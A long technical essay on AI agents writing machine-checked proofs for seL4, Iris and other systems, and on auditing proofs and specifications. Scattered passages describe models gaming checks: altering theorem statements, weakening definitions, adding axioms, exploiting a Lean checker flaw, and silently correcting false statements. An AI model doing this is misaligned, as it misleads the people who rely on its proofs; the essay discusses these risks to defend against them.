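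Long proofs were the main weakness of step search on seL4, and Aria looks much stronger on them. Opus 4.7 reliably wrote proofs of more than 200 lines. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.7 on a file of 40 lemmas with short proofs, though it took about seven times as long. It often failed on lemmas whose proofs ran past about 50 lines, even after 30 retries. That gap could matter a great deal to an organisation that must keep its code on its own hardware.

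Opus 4.7 may well have seen Iris's proofs in training, because Iris has been public since 2015, so these results could partly reflect memory. Kan and colleagues reply that, except for trivial one-line proofs, the agent's proofs differ from the originals. As with seL4, that rules out copying but not remembering which lemmas are useful. The Lean lemmas are better evidence because no Lean proofs of them existed, although Rocq proofs of the same mathematics did. The paper is also unclear about how much the agent could copy from nearby proofs. One passage implies that the files contained no human proofs of any target lemma, and another implies that only the proof under test was missing. Seeing neighbouring proofs would have made many lemmas easier to prove.

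Kan and colleagues conclude that fixed proof strategies hold models back. Their results don't isolate this effect, because the earlier systems also used much weaker models. A fair test would run Opus 4.7 inside one of the older search programs, which they didn't do. Their results do show that a strong model no longer needs such a program to prove lemmas of this kind.

### Agents working in Isabelle

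Iris is in Rocq, but seL4's proofs are in Isabelle, so it matters whether agents can use Isabelle equally well. Several tools now connect them to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to software. Kevin Kappelmann's PIDE MCP gives an agent a live view of Isabelle, much like the one a person has in Isabelle's editor. *Isabelle-MCP* is an early-stage alternative for agents running without supervision. The agent edits theory files on disk and then retrieves the proof states from Isabelle. Two more tools, I/Q and I/R, let an agent edit proofs in the editor or explore a theory outside it.

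*A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes the longest published run with PIDE MCP, from the summer of 2026. Traytel asked Claude to formalise the main theorem of a new paper in financial mathematics. He is an Isabelle expert but knew little about the subject, and he chose it partly so that he wouldn't be tempted to check on the agent every hour.

His prompt was essentially one sentence telling Claude to formalise the paper in Isabelle using PIDE MCP. After that he mostly encouraged it to keep going, and sometimes suggested looking in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a large public collection of Isabelle work, before defining a new concept. Claude Fable 5 worked until it reached the limits of his subscription. Claude Opus 5 then continued from Fable's notes, plans and unfinished proofs. The proof was complete after three weeks of nearly continuous work and was over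 100,000 lines long.

That is about half the length of the original seL4 proof, but the comparison makes the agent's work look larger than it is, because agents write long proofs. Paulson's *AI and Isabelle* describes a geometry proof that grew from 214 lines in HOL Light to nearly 1,500 when Claude moved it to Isabelle, mostly through needless calculation. Paulson cut it to 900 lines, partly with automatic tools. Traytel's theorem is also mathematical, so the run did not test reasoning about C code or machine words. It is good evidence that an agent can keep working on a large Isabelle project for weeks.

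Paulson wants people to inspect machine-written proofs and make them readable. He rejects treating them like compiler output, which almost nobody reads, because a program has a precise meaning while a mathematical text has gaps and errors, so somebody needs to check how the agent interpreted it. When Claude ported a theorem about fair games from Lean to Isabelle fully automatically in a few hours, he admitted that he had no idea whether the result was correct.

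For l4v there is also a practical reason, since its maintainers have to repair the proofs whenever the kernel changes. Aria partly addresses this. Once Rocq accepts a proof, a second agent with no memory of the first rewrites it to be shorter, clearer and less dependent on automatically generated names, and Rocq checks the new version. In one example, the rewrite shortened a long list of repeated steps to about the length of the expert's proof. Nobody has yet measured whether such proofs take less work to maintain.

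### What the Iris results imply for seL4

Nobody appears to have published results from running a 2026 frontier agent on l4v. The published seL4 success rates come from small trained models, older general-purpose models inside a fixed search, or plain prompting. seL4's maintainers also don't seem to have published a position on accepting model-written proofs, and Proofcraft's announcement of its August 2026 confidentiality proof doesn't mention language models. Agents have written proofs for other systems software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

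A current agent would probably do better than the 77.6% that He and colleagues reached on seL4 theorems. Their model often made up lemma names, and an agent can avoid most such errors by looking names up. Their system also did poorly on long proofs, which Opus 4.7 handled well in Iris. Traytel's run makes it unlikely that Isabelle itself would be the obstacle.

There are several reasons not to assume a success rate near 100%. One is that an agent depends on quick feedback, but some steps in the C refinement proof are slow to check even when each lemma is isolated in its own session.

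The Iris proofs also differ in kind from seL4's. Most of the Iris core is abstract theory, built from lemmas that experts have kept small and general, and Kan and colleagues found that smaller lemmas are easier for the agent. seL4's refinement proofs deal with real C code, with its pointers, machine words and memory layout, and AutoReal had its lowest success rate on them. The RustBelt lemmas are closer to seL4's proofs, but they concern library code rewritten in a small model of Rust.

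Aria has the same main limitation as the seL4 tests. Every lemma in the Iris core was true, and experts had already chosen the definitions and intermediate lemmas, so proving the lemmas again doesn't test whether an agent can make those choices. The Galois project did test this, and its agent struggled most with definitions and refactoring, although models have improved a great deal since then.

Testing an agent on seL4's existing theorems would not take long. At Aria's average of 321 seconds each, the 2,792 theorems in He and colleagues' test would take about 250 hours of model time, plus the time Isabelle needs for checking. It would be most informative to start with the roughly 625 theorems that their system failed to prove, which would take about five days even at the slower pace of the Rust lemmas.

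## Checking that the accepted theorem is the intended one

Nobody can carefully read a proof of 100,000 lines, but the proof checker has already tested every inference, so we can know that the theorem holds without reading the proof, even if it is clumsy. Maintainers may still want readable proofs because they are easier to maintain.

The same goes for the helper lemmas a model invents. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026), a scheme for grading Lean proofs, mentions the lemma log(x/x) = 0, which holds in Lean even for x = 0 because Lean defines both 0/0 and log 0 as 0. A mathematician would find this lemma odd, but it can't make a finished proof of another theorem wrong. People need to read only the final statement, the definitions it depends on, and the statement of any lemma that still lacks a proof.

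It is reasonable to have a model write proofs because a proof checker verifies them. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), AI agents write most of the proofs about Rust code. The team doesn't have to trust the agents, but it does have to trust the Rust compiler, the tools that translate Rust into Lean, and Lean's proof checker.

However, a successful build does not guarantee that the intended theorem was proved. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026), who built an agent that proves Rocq theorems about real-time scheduling, warn in *ProsaBuddy* that a file can compile after an agent has changed the theorem, weakened a definition or added an axiom, which is a statement the proof assistant accepts without proof. This can happen without hostile intent, because a model rewarded in training for accepted proofs may learn to pass the check without proving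 what was intended. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately misleading ones.

### The checks in order

The procedure below assumes that people have already agreed on a formal statement. Whether that statement expresses the real requirement is a separate question.

1. Before the model starts, save the theorem statement, its definitions and the libraries it uses somewhere the model can't write.
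2. When the model has finished, throw away all compiled files and rebuild from source, in an isolated environment and with recorded versions of every tool.
3. Compare the theorem statement with the saved one.
4. Compare every definition the statement uses, directly or through other definitions.
5. List the placeholders and axioms the theorem depends on, including those in the lemmas it cites, and accept only the ones agreed beforehand.
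6. Run the whole proof through the proof checker again, preferably with a second checker that other people wrote.

Step 4 is the easiest to forget. For example, the theorem `cap_swap_valid_objs` depends on the definition of `valid_objs`, which is in another file. If an agent edited that definition, the theorem's meaning would change even though its wording stayed the same. Böving, Rute and Wieser (2025), discussing proof-judging tools in the Lean community's chat, point out that identical text can produce different results in different files. A reliable comparison therefore has to use the proof assistant's internal representation of the text.

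| Check | Isabelle | Rocq | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rebuild | `isabelle build -c` | Delete compiled files and recompile | `lake clean`, then `lake build` |
| Same statement and definitions | Insert the model's proof into a clean copy of the theory | Compare parsed source files, as in ProsaBuddy | comparator |
| Placeholders | `thm_oracles`; normal builds also reject "sorry" | `Print Assumptions` | `#print axioms` |
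| New axioms | Search the changed files for `axiomatization` | `Print Assumptions` | `#print axioms` |
| Second run of the checker | Export the full proofs to a separate checker | `rocqchk` | `lean4checker`, or an independent checker such as Nanoda |

Checking for added axioms takes the most care in Isabelle. A normal Lean proof depends on at most three standard axioms, so any other axiom is easy to spot. Isabelle treats every definition as an axiom internally, which can hide an added one among many others. Its `thm_oracles` command lists placeholders and results taken from trusted outside code, but not user-declared axioms. For l4v, the simplest arrangement is to accept only proof text and helper lemmas from the model and have a script insert them into a clean checkout.

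### Keeping the judge away from the proof's author

Lean has the most complete tool for this job, Comparator, which is described on its page in Reservoir, Lean's package index. A person writes a challenge file containing the theorem with a placeholder for the proof. The model supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. Comparator builds each file in a sandbox that limits what the file's code can access, and exports the results to a plain format. It then checks that every declaration used in the theorem's statement is the same in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that Lean's proof checker accepts the proof.

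The sandbox matters because building a Lean file can run code contained in that file. The person running comparator must not have compiled the solution on that machine beforehand, because that code could have altered the challenge. If the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in, comparator can check only the definition's name and type. The solver might choose a definition that makes the theorem trivial, so somebody has to read it.

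The Lean Language Reference once recommended comparator only for high-risk cases such as proof competitions and marketplaces. The current edition adds "unaligned AI" to that list and advises using the tool whenever a proof might be malicious.

Comparator is too slow to run on every attempt in a large search. *AXLE* (2026) describes a faster service that rejects placeholders, non-standard axioms and statements that don't match a separate file. It would be sensible to use something like AXLE while the model is working and comparator on the proofs to be kept. Either may reject a good proof. Böving and colleagues mention tools that fail a proof over tiny differences in syntax, so rejected proofs are worth inspecting.

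Liu and colleagues wrote their own audit for Rocq. The agent works in a sandbox with read-only libraries, and a separate process then checks that Rocq accepts the file, that the proof contains only commands that advance or query the proof state, and that nothing outside the proof has changed except imports from two trusted libraries. The audit inspects the source text, not the finished proof object, so they have to trust the compiler, the tactics, the libraries and their own script as well as Rocq's proof checker. Adding `Print Assumptions` and `rocqchk` would probably shorten that list.

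For seL4, PROMISE does a simpler version of the same check by rebuilding the whole theory after each successful proof. Ahn and colleagues have also published all the generated proofs, so others can repeat the check.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, a system of agents that verified parts of the messaging software Signal, shows how much reading such a gate can save. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that Lean's proof checker tests the agents' roughly 6.5 million lines of proof against about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor semantics. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, put the proof at over three million lines. By either figure, the part people must trust is less than 1% of the size of the proof. The agents also flagged roughly 1% of the codebase for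 closer human review.

### An audit: 62 instructions announced, 51 proved

SP1 Hypercube, made by Succinct Labs, runs a program and produces a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. It represents each RISC-V instruction as a set of equations. In October 2025, Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had verified 62 instructions in Lean. For each instruction, the theorem should be that any values satisfying its equations describe the step the official RISC-V specification requires.

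Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, published by the Ethereum Foundation's zkEVM team, compared this announcement with the code. He counts 51 instructions with complete and correct proofs. Nethermind had taken on the 41 arithmetic and logic instructions, and 40 of those proofs hold up. Succinct did the other 21 itself, and 11 hold up. The remaining 11 instructions fell short for different reasons:

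| Instructions | Problem | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| LUI, AUIPC, LD | No theorem | Matching the announcement against the theorems |
| LB, LBU | The proof relies on an unfinished lemma | Listing axioms |
| LH, LHU, LW, LWU | The same, and the specification loads one byte instead of two or four | Listing axioms; reading definitions |
| SLTI | Two assumptions contradict each other | Looking for a case that satisfies all the assumptions |
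| JALR | An assumption rules out valid inputs | Reading the assumptions; testing |

Listing axioms takes seconds and would have exposed six of the eleven. It would have missed SLTI, whose theorem had a complete proof. Because of a copying error, the theorem's hypotheses required one value to be both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean correctly accepted the proof, but the theorem established nothing about the instruction. Comparator would also have accepted it if the challenge file contained the same mistake. The implementation of SLTI was correct, and the intended theorem was easy to prove once someone fixed the error.

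JALR is the instruction with an actual bug. It makes the program jump to an address found by adding two numbers and then setting the lowest bit of the sum to zero. SP1 left out the last step and required the raw sum to be a multiple of 4. If the sum is 4,097, the specification requires a jump to 4,096, but SP1 can't produce a proof for this valid program. The theorem assumed the same condition as SP1, which excluded every input that would have exposed the bug. A standard set of RISC-V conformance tests found it.

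The bug makes SP1 fail on some valid programs, but it doesn't make SP1 accept a false result. The verification was meant only to rule out false results, so Gunton treats JALR as outside its scope, although the announcement had used the broader word "correctness". Succinct fixed the bug in its next release.

The proofs also use four axioms of their own. Two state that optional features are switched off, and two state that a memory-permission check always succeeds. Gunton considers the last two well founded, since the proofs assume them only because Lean couldn't work through a long loop in the specification. A person therefore has to judge whether an unexpected axiom is a defect.

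After the JALR discovery, Alex Hicks had an AI agent list every theorem with its goal and assumptions and judge each against the RISC-V specification. This turned up the empty SLTI theorem and the wrong load specifications. The technique takes little effort and is worth copying, though models are uneven at judging statements. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the results that Gemini 3.8 Flash judged to be formalised had formal statements weaker than the originals. GPT-6 Sol made no such errors but recognised only 52.4% of the results that had been formalised.

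Some checks can catch an empty theorem without relying on anyone's judgement. One is to find a concrete case that satisfies all the assumptions. Another is to reintroduce a known bug and see whether the proof still succeeds. The AlphaProof Code team did something similar with two old Signal bugs.

Gunton also recommends stating a few theorems about the whole system instead of dozens about its parts, so that readers don't have to work out what the separate theorems prove together. The SP1 repository didn't record which version of SP1 its equations came from, so he asks for pinned versions and a rebuild after every relevant change.

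Counting proved theorems can mislead in the same way. Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten projects on a public platform where people and models try to prove that computers can multiply large integers faster than the best established bound. The platform marked 87.9% of the entries as proved and five of the ten projects as finished, but only three of those five had proved their full claim, while the other two covered special cases. In a separate session, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash proved 21 valid theorems, none of which brought it closer to its target. A single auditor made these judgements, so a second might grade some borderline cases differently.

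### How far to trust the proof checker

Soundness bugs, which allow a proof of a false statement, are uncommon but do occur. Nobody appears to keep a count of them across proof assistants, but Rocq's developers maintain a public list of critical bugs with dozens of entries over the system's history. In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu reported a gap in Isabelle's checks on definitions that permitted a contradiction, and Isabelle's developers then closed it. Lean had the flaw that Kumar used in his false refutation of the Collatz conjecture.

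Models have benefited from a flaw of this general kind at least once. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that versions of Lean before 4.20.0 could report success for a proof that hadn't passed the normal check. At least three published successes of the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this flaw. It was in the software around the proof checker, and re-checking the stored proof is meant to catch such cases.

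Some Lean tactics run compiled code and have the proof checker accept the answer. This adds Lean's whole compiler to the trusted base, which can undo the advantage of a small, well-studied core. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* notes that compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements. Comparator's usual settings reject proofs that use these tactics. The Aeneas project allows two of the tactics and lists them among the things it trusts, which is acceptable as long as readers know.

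A second checker helps only if it doesn't have the same flaws as the first, and Nanoda accepted Kumar's false proof just as Lean did. Still, Lean now comes with five checkers, two of them formally verified, and running several takes little beyond computer time, which makes it feasible even for enormous proofs. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with Claude, that was about 17.4 million lines long. Mickus and Petkevičius describe how reviewers confirmed that the statement matched the definition in Lean's mathematical library and ran independent checkers over the whole proof, rather than reading it line by line.

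The more proof models write, the more likely a checker is to accept a faulty step. Suppose that one faulty step in a billion gets through an undiscovered flaw in the checker. He and colleagues logged 7.77 million steps from failed proof searches on seL4. Even if all of those were faulty, the expected number accepted would be less than 0.01, compared with about one for a billion faulty steps. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) puts a single verification project by Claude at a billion lines of Rocq, and each accepted line may have several rejected attempts behind it.

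Training could make a model exploit flaws more often, because rewarding accepted proofs makes the model more likely to repeat whatever worked. A person who stumbles on a flaw usually notices that the result is absurd and reports it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* therefore recommends using the strictest available checks during training as well as at the end.

Keles is more concerned about losing an informal safeguard. People used to assume that the theorems about a verified compiler or operating-system kernel were meaningful, because experts had spent years on the work and staked their reputations on it, and others had reviewed it and built on it. A model can now produce a large proof in weeks, without that history. Keles would like people to name the properties proved and the assumptions made instead of calling software "formally verified".

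The SP1 case supports that emphasis, since none of its eleven shortfalls involved an error in Lean's proof checker. A second checker can run without supervision, so a reviewer's time is better spent on the theorem's statement, definitions and assumptions.

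## Writing and reviewing the specification

A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. In *The proof is in the spec*, an article from the company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out that this leaves open whether the formal model matches the code and whether the specification matches what people want. Faithfulness is the degree of match in either case. No proof checker can measure it, because how the code actually runs and what its users want are both outside the formal text.

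### A model that doesn't match its code

ZooKeeper is a service that coordinates groups of servers, which elect a leader by voting. In its code, each server keeps a table with one entry per sender, so a sender's new vote replaces its old one. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* (2026) describes a model of this code that Claude Sonnet wrote in TLA+, a specification language for concurrent and distributed systems. The TLA+ model adds votes to a set and never removes any. If server 2 votes for server 1 and then switches to server 3, a real server keeps only server 2's new vote, but a modelled server keeps both. A majority count in the model can therefore include a vote that server 2 has withdrawn.

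The same model also ignores any message from a later election round than the server's own. A real server advances its own round number before processing the message, so the model lacks a step that occurs in every election. Missing behaviour is usually more dangerous than extra behaviour, which refinement allows, because the proof doesn't cover bugs in a missing step.

A formal model that doesn't match the code can still help find bugs, because a person can check each suspected bug in the real code. Tolmach and Klaus cite Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. He had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software libraries, mostly in Lean, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus call this good news, but it doesn't show that the library is now correct.

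### A specification that doesn't match its intent

The smallest example comes from Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*. They started with a correct step of reasoning: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 45, because 3^(x+2) is 9 times 3^x. They changed 45 to 51, which makes the step false, and gave it to Kimina, a small model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. Kimina's translation amounts to this:

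for every natural number x, if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51

The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so no natural number satisfies the assumption. The theorem is vacuous, like the SLTI theorem in the SP1 audit, so Lean will accept a proof of it. When the step was correct, Kimina had rightly made x a real number.

A weak specification rules out some incorrect implementations but allows others. For example, a model wrote a contract for `min_sublist`, a function that should return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The contract requires the result to be as short as the shortest list in the collection, but doesn't require it to be one of the lists in the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a function that returned [9] would satisfy the contract.

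Specifications can also be too strong. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a specification can be wrong, using a program that searches a sorted array for a number k. The program must return the first position of k, counting from zero, or −1 if k is absent.

| Fault in the specification | Case that exposes it | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs must be strictly increasing | 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 is a valid input | No guarantee for arrays with repeated numbers |
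| Inputs need not be sorted | 3, 2, 3 is not a valid input | A correct binary search fails |
| The answer −1 is forbidden | Searching for 24 in the first array | A correct program fails |
| Any position of k will do | Position 3 for 20, which first occurs at position 1 | A wrong program can pass |

People tend to notice the two faults in the middle rows, because nobody can finish the proof. The faults in the first and last rows don't block the proof, so they can go unnoticed. The JALR theorem had the first-row fault, since its assumption excluded valid inputs, and `min_sublist` had the last-row fault.

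### How well models specify systems code

*OSVBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to seL4. It uses Hyperkernel, a research operating-system kernel whose verifier uses the automatic prover Z3 instead of human-written proofs. In each task, the model must specify when one of 49 system calls succeeds and how that call changes the kernel's state. The model receives an English description of the call, its code, the assumptions about the hardware and five worked examples, totaling 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. The code is correct in 49 of the 245 tasks, and the rest each contain one to five planted bugs, such as a missing bounds check or a memory leak.

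Each answer is graded by running the verifier on a range of kernel implementations, first with the model's specification and then with a reference specification. The answer counts as correct only if both specifications give the same results, so a model that copies a planted bug into its specification fails.

The best of the 12 models, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro, succeeded on 55.1% of the tasks. Another 23.7% of its specifications didn't run, and 21.2% ran but described the wrong behaviour. Slightly fewer of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's specifications failed to run, but 32.7% described the wrong behaviour. Error messages from the verifier helped little. GPT-4o used them to repair 14.7% of its faulty specifications in a first round and 1.6% of the remaining ones in a second. All five models that Li and colleagues tried without worked examples scored zero.

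These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the effect of bugs in the code may persist. Planted bugs lowered the score in 53 of 60 comparisons, and Doubao reached 63.3% when the code was correct. Li and colleagues think the bugs made the description harder to understand. The models probably also sometimes specified what the code did instead of what the description asked for. As far as possible, a specification should be written from the requirements, without looking at the code.

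Larger systems are harder to specify. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked language models to describe eleven real systems in TLA+, from simple locks to Etcd, a widely used database that keeps copies of its data consistent through a protocol called Raft. They scored each specification on whether its syntax is valid, it runs, it conforms to recorded runs of the real system, and it satisfies known invariants. Claude Sonnet 4 got full marks for a spinlock, the simplest of the systems. For Etcd, its conformance score was 8%, or 15% when an agent translated the code statement by statement.

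The team repeated the test in 2026 with newer models. According to the SIGOPS article, most scored near 100% on syntax, but average scores were about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. Many answers were textbook descriptions of a protocol. When the team asked Claude to specify Etcd, it produced roughly the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which bears little resemblance to how Etcd divides up its work.

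The 46% applies to models working without the tools of a coding agent. The same team has since built Specula, an agent that can read a repository and revise the TLA+ model it writes, and reports full scores on conformance and invariants. The team tested its own agent on its own benchmark, and recorded runs can't show conformance on code paths they didn't exercise. The result still suggests that the low average reflects how the models were set up at least as much as their ability.

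### Contracts for single functions

Verus is a verifier for Rust in which each function has a contract, made up of a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its result. Agarwal and colleagues gave agents 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and asked them to write only the contract. Each agent had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro's contracts passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex's on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6's on 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21% and 26%, partly because many of their contracts didn't compile.

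Writing the program was often easier than specifying it. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty contract and asked the model for an ordinary Python solution to each, and it solved 153.

In the usual workflow, a model writes the contract and a proof that the code meets it, and the attempt counts as a success if Verus accepts the file. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 7,081 accepted files from mostly older models, including GPT-4o. They checked that the contract was not vacuous, that it gave the right result on test cases, and that Verus could prove it equivalent to a reference contract. Only 42.3% of the files passed all three checks.

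That figure is probably too harsh. For more than half of the contracts that failed, the only evidence was an equivalence proof that Verus couldn't complete, and such a proof can fail even when the contracts are equivalent. Roughly 24% of the accepted files had firmer evidence against them, either a failed test case or a proof that the contract was vacuous. Vacuity was rare, at 104 files, so most faulty contracts did impose a requirement, but an incorrect one.

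Wang and colleagues also identified 61 suspicious reference contracts and judged 36 of them probably defective. When they added a missing guarantee to one, 10 of the 11 model-written contracts that had failed against it turned out to be equivalent to the corrected version. As the faulty references in the CLEVER benchmark also show, human authorship or approval is weak evidence that a specification is right.

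### Silent correction

Cornish and colleagues call Kimina's treatment of 3^x = 5 a silent correction, meaning that the system translated a false statement into a provable one. To measure how common this is, they took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions and had a model introduce a small error into each. They then asked eight systems to translate both versions into Lean and used an automatic prover to try to prove or refute each translation. A proof of the damaged version's translation is strong evidence of silent correction. The method gives a lower bound, because the prover misses some proofs and because a translation can change the original's meaning without becoming provable.

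All four models trained specially for translation often silently corrected errors in the statements they translated. Goedel, which handled correct statements best, generally did so most often. Cornish and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of training on true statements. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, corrected far fewer errors. A translator that silently corrects errors is nearly useless to someone who writes a specification to find bugs.

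Feedback from the proof assistant can lead a model to write more statements that compile but have the wrong meaning, because error messages push it towards text that the proof assistant accepts, whatever that text means. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 227 statements from university textbooks to translate into Lean and had two models judge whether each translation kept the meaning. Without tools, 54 translations compiled and the judges accepted 45. When GPT-5.2 could see Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. Feedback nearly tripled the number of accepted translations, but it also raised the number that compiled and failed the judges from 9 to 76.

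*LeanSide* (2026), which describes a system that checks students' proofs, found the same mechanism in practice. Experts judged that the system had unfaithfully translated 18 of the 1,038 correct steps and 22 of the 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the system fixed a student's small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, because the Lean version wouldn't compile otherwise.

Recent models seem to do much better on textbook statements. The GPT-5.2 agent in *Beyond Compilation*, with all its tools, compiled 87.2% of the statements but had only 57.7% accepted, and human reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections as real errors. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83.3% accepted without tools. Two models then reviewed the 54 Astra and Opus translations that the judge had rejected and found real errors in only four. They attributed the other rejections to mistakes by the judge or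 defects in the textbook statements. The true error rate could be higher, because nobody reviewed the accepted translations, one of the reviewers was Opus 5.5 itself, and the textbooks are public. Even so, the evidence no longer supports a general claim that models can't state things faithfully, though their statements should still be checked because the few wrong ones look just like the rest.

### Connecting the model to the code

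A review can start with the formal model of the code. The safest way to produce this model is mechanical translation, in which a program converts the source code using fixed rules that follow a mathematical definition of each language construct. seL4's C code is translated into Isabelle this way. Such a translator doesn't skip an error path because it looks unimportant. It may contain mistakes, but correcting a rule fixes every translation that used it, whereas correcting a language model's output fixes only that output. Engineers can also prove a translator correct one construct at a time, as was done for the C compiler CompCert.

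Sometimes the formal model should be more abstract than the code, as seL4's abstract specification is. A refinement proof is then needed to connect the two. Tolmach and Klaus observe that people who let a language model formalise their code tend to skip this proof.

Differential testing takes less effort. The engineer runs the program and an executable version of the model on the same inputs and compares the results. SysMoBench uses a similar method with recorded runs of the program. It splits each run into triples of a state, an action and the next state, then checks whether the model's version of the action allows the same transition. A single triple in which a ZooKeeper server changes its vote would expose a model that stores votes in a set and never removes old ones. The method catches wrong data structures and missing steps, but only in behavior that was recorded. In one case, there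 was no recording of a particular operation on an Asterinas lock, so the test could not check it.

### Testing the specification

The next step is to prove that the assumptions can all be true together, which takes only one example. For the theorem about 3^x = 5, the search for an example would have failed immediately. For a kernel, a natural candidate is the state just after startup. This check catches only contradictions. The JALR theorem would have passed it because its assumption held for many inputs, so a reviewer should also try an example of every kind of input that the requirements mention.

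Then the reviewer collects behaviours that are known to be wrong and checks that the specification rejects them. People tend to skip this step because ordinary test suites contain only correct answers. When Agarwal and colleagues tested contracts only on valid inputs and right answers, GPT-5.3-Codex appeared to succeed on 76.6% of the problems, compared with 57.8% on the full tests. The wrong answers came mostly from Codeforces contestants, who earn credit for making one another's programs fail. For a kernel, the reviewer could use past security bugs.

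Bad examples work best when they break one rule at a time. Wang and colleagues damaged 943 contracts to check whether their test cases would detect the changes. In one, they deleted the condition that a number N must be positive. Every invalid input in the test set also broke the rule that the array must have length N, so the damaged contract still rejected them all and the tests missed the deletion. The tests caught 334 of the 415 contracts with weakened postconditions.

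Proving expected consequences goes further, because a theorem covers cases that nobody thought to test. The reviewer states a property that should follow from the specification and asks for a proof. For the array search, one such property is that the answer is unique. The proof fails under the specification that accepts any position of k, because positions 1, 2 and 3 are all acceptable when searching for 20. In Hyperkernel, one required consequence is that a memory page with an owner is never marked as free. seL4's integrity and confidentiality theorems are much larger examples of the same kind of check. Somebody still has to choose the consequences, so a requirement that everyone has forgotten will be missing from this list as well as from the specification.

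### What a human reader can and cannot do

A person who didn't write the specification should also read it. Another model can review it first, but isn't a substitute for that person. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own contracts, it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed a test.

Human readers aren't very consistent either. One statement in *Beyond Compilation* claimed that a set of square matrices closed under multiplication and inverses must contain the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the assumptions and the statement is false. Three reviewers graded the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. On a random sample of another system's translations, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases.

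That is a good reason to have two people read the specification separately and compare notes, and to leave this reading until tools have removed the faults they can find. An attempt to prove the matrix statement would have turned up the counterexample without a reader having to remember how the library treats inverses. People still have to judge whether the specification requires the right thing, because that question has no formal answer.

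### Does cheap proof make specification the scarce work?

Tolmach and Klaus argue that it does. Their example is a queue that several threads share. Someone first has to decide whether to prove that memory stays safe, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that no thread can block the others. Someone also has to decide whether memory can run out and which operations happen in a single step. Their company sells verification, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but people do have to make these decisions, because searching for a proof doesn't settle them.

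seL4's history seems at first to point the other way. Li and colleagues give 7 person-months for writing the formal specification, against 11 person-years for the proof, so the specification was about a twentieth of the work. That is consistent with the argument, though. If proofs became free, the twentieth would be most of what was left.

The seven months also exclude the time spent finding many of the specification's faults, because the team found them only during the refinement proofs and the accounts record that time as proof effort. If a model does the proving, it has to report such faults instead of working around them, and the research on silent correction shows that some models don't. The model therefore needs an explicit way to report that a goal looks false, as the agents in the CLEVER tests had.

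A reviewer also has to read seL4's abstract specification, which is thousands of lines long and deliberately weak in places. For example, it omits the scheduling policy, and a reviewer who missed this would think the theorem proves more than it does. The reviewer can mostly skip the invariants because, like other helper lemmas, they can't make the final theorem false.

Specifications become easier to review when proofs take less work. Proving integrity and confidentiality took the seL4 team separate research projects. If a model can attempt such a proof in days, a reviewer can have it try to prove dozens of properties that the specification should imply, and look closely at those that fail. Models can also draft specifications, and recent results suggest that their drafts are often good. The scarce parts of the work are then knowing what the system is for and noticing when a formal specification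 fails to capture it.

How much scrutiny a specification needs depends on the project. When engineers port seL4's proofs to another processor, most of the abstract specification already exists, and experts have examined it and proved theorems about it for more than fifteen years. Work saved on the proofs therefore reduces the total work by almost as much. The first specification for a new device driver or file system has no such history, so reviewers should be more suspicious of it than of the proof.

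## Proving the compiled program instead of the source

Even a complete proof about C code, against a specification that everyone agrees on, doesn't by itself show that the compiled program is correct. A compiler such as GCC turns the C code into machine instructions, and the theorem holds for those instructions only if the compiler translated the code correctly. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) lists the compiler first among the things that seL4's original proof assumed to be correct.

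Compilers make mistakes. The seL4 Foundation quotes a study in which researchers tested many compilers on randomly generated C programs. As of early 2011, they had found every compiler producing wrong code except a development version of CompCert, the compiler with a correctness proof, which they had tested for about six CPU-years. The seL4 Foundation also reports that its developers have found small defects in seL4's own compiler assumptions, but none in the verified C code.

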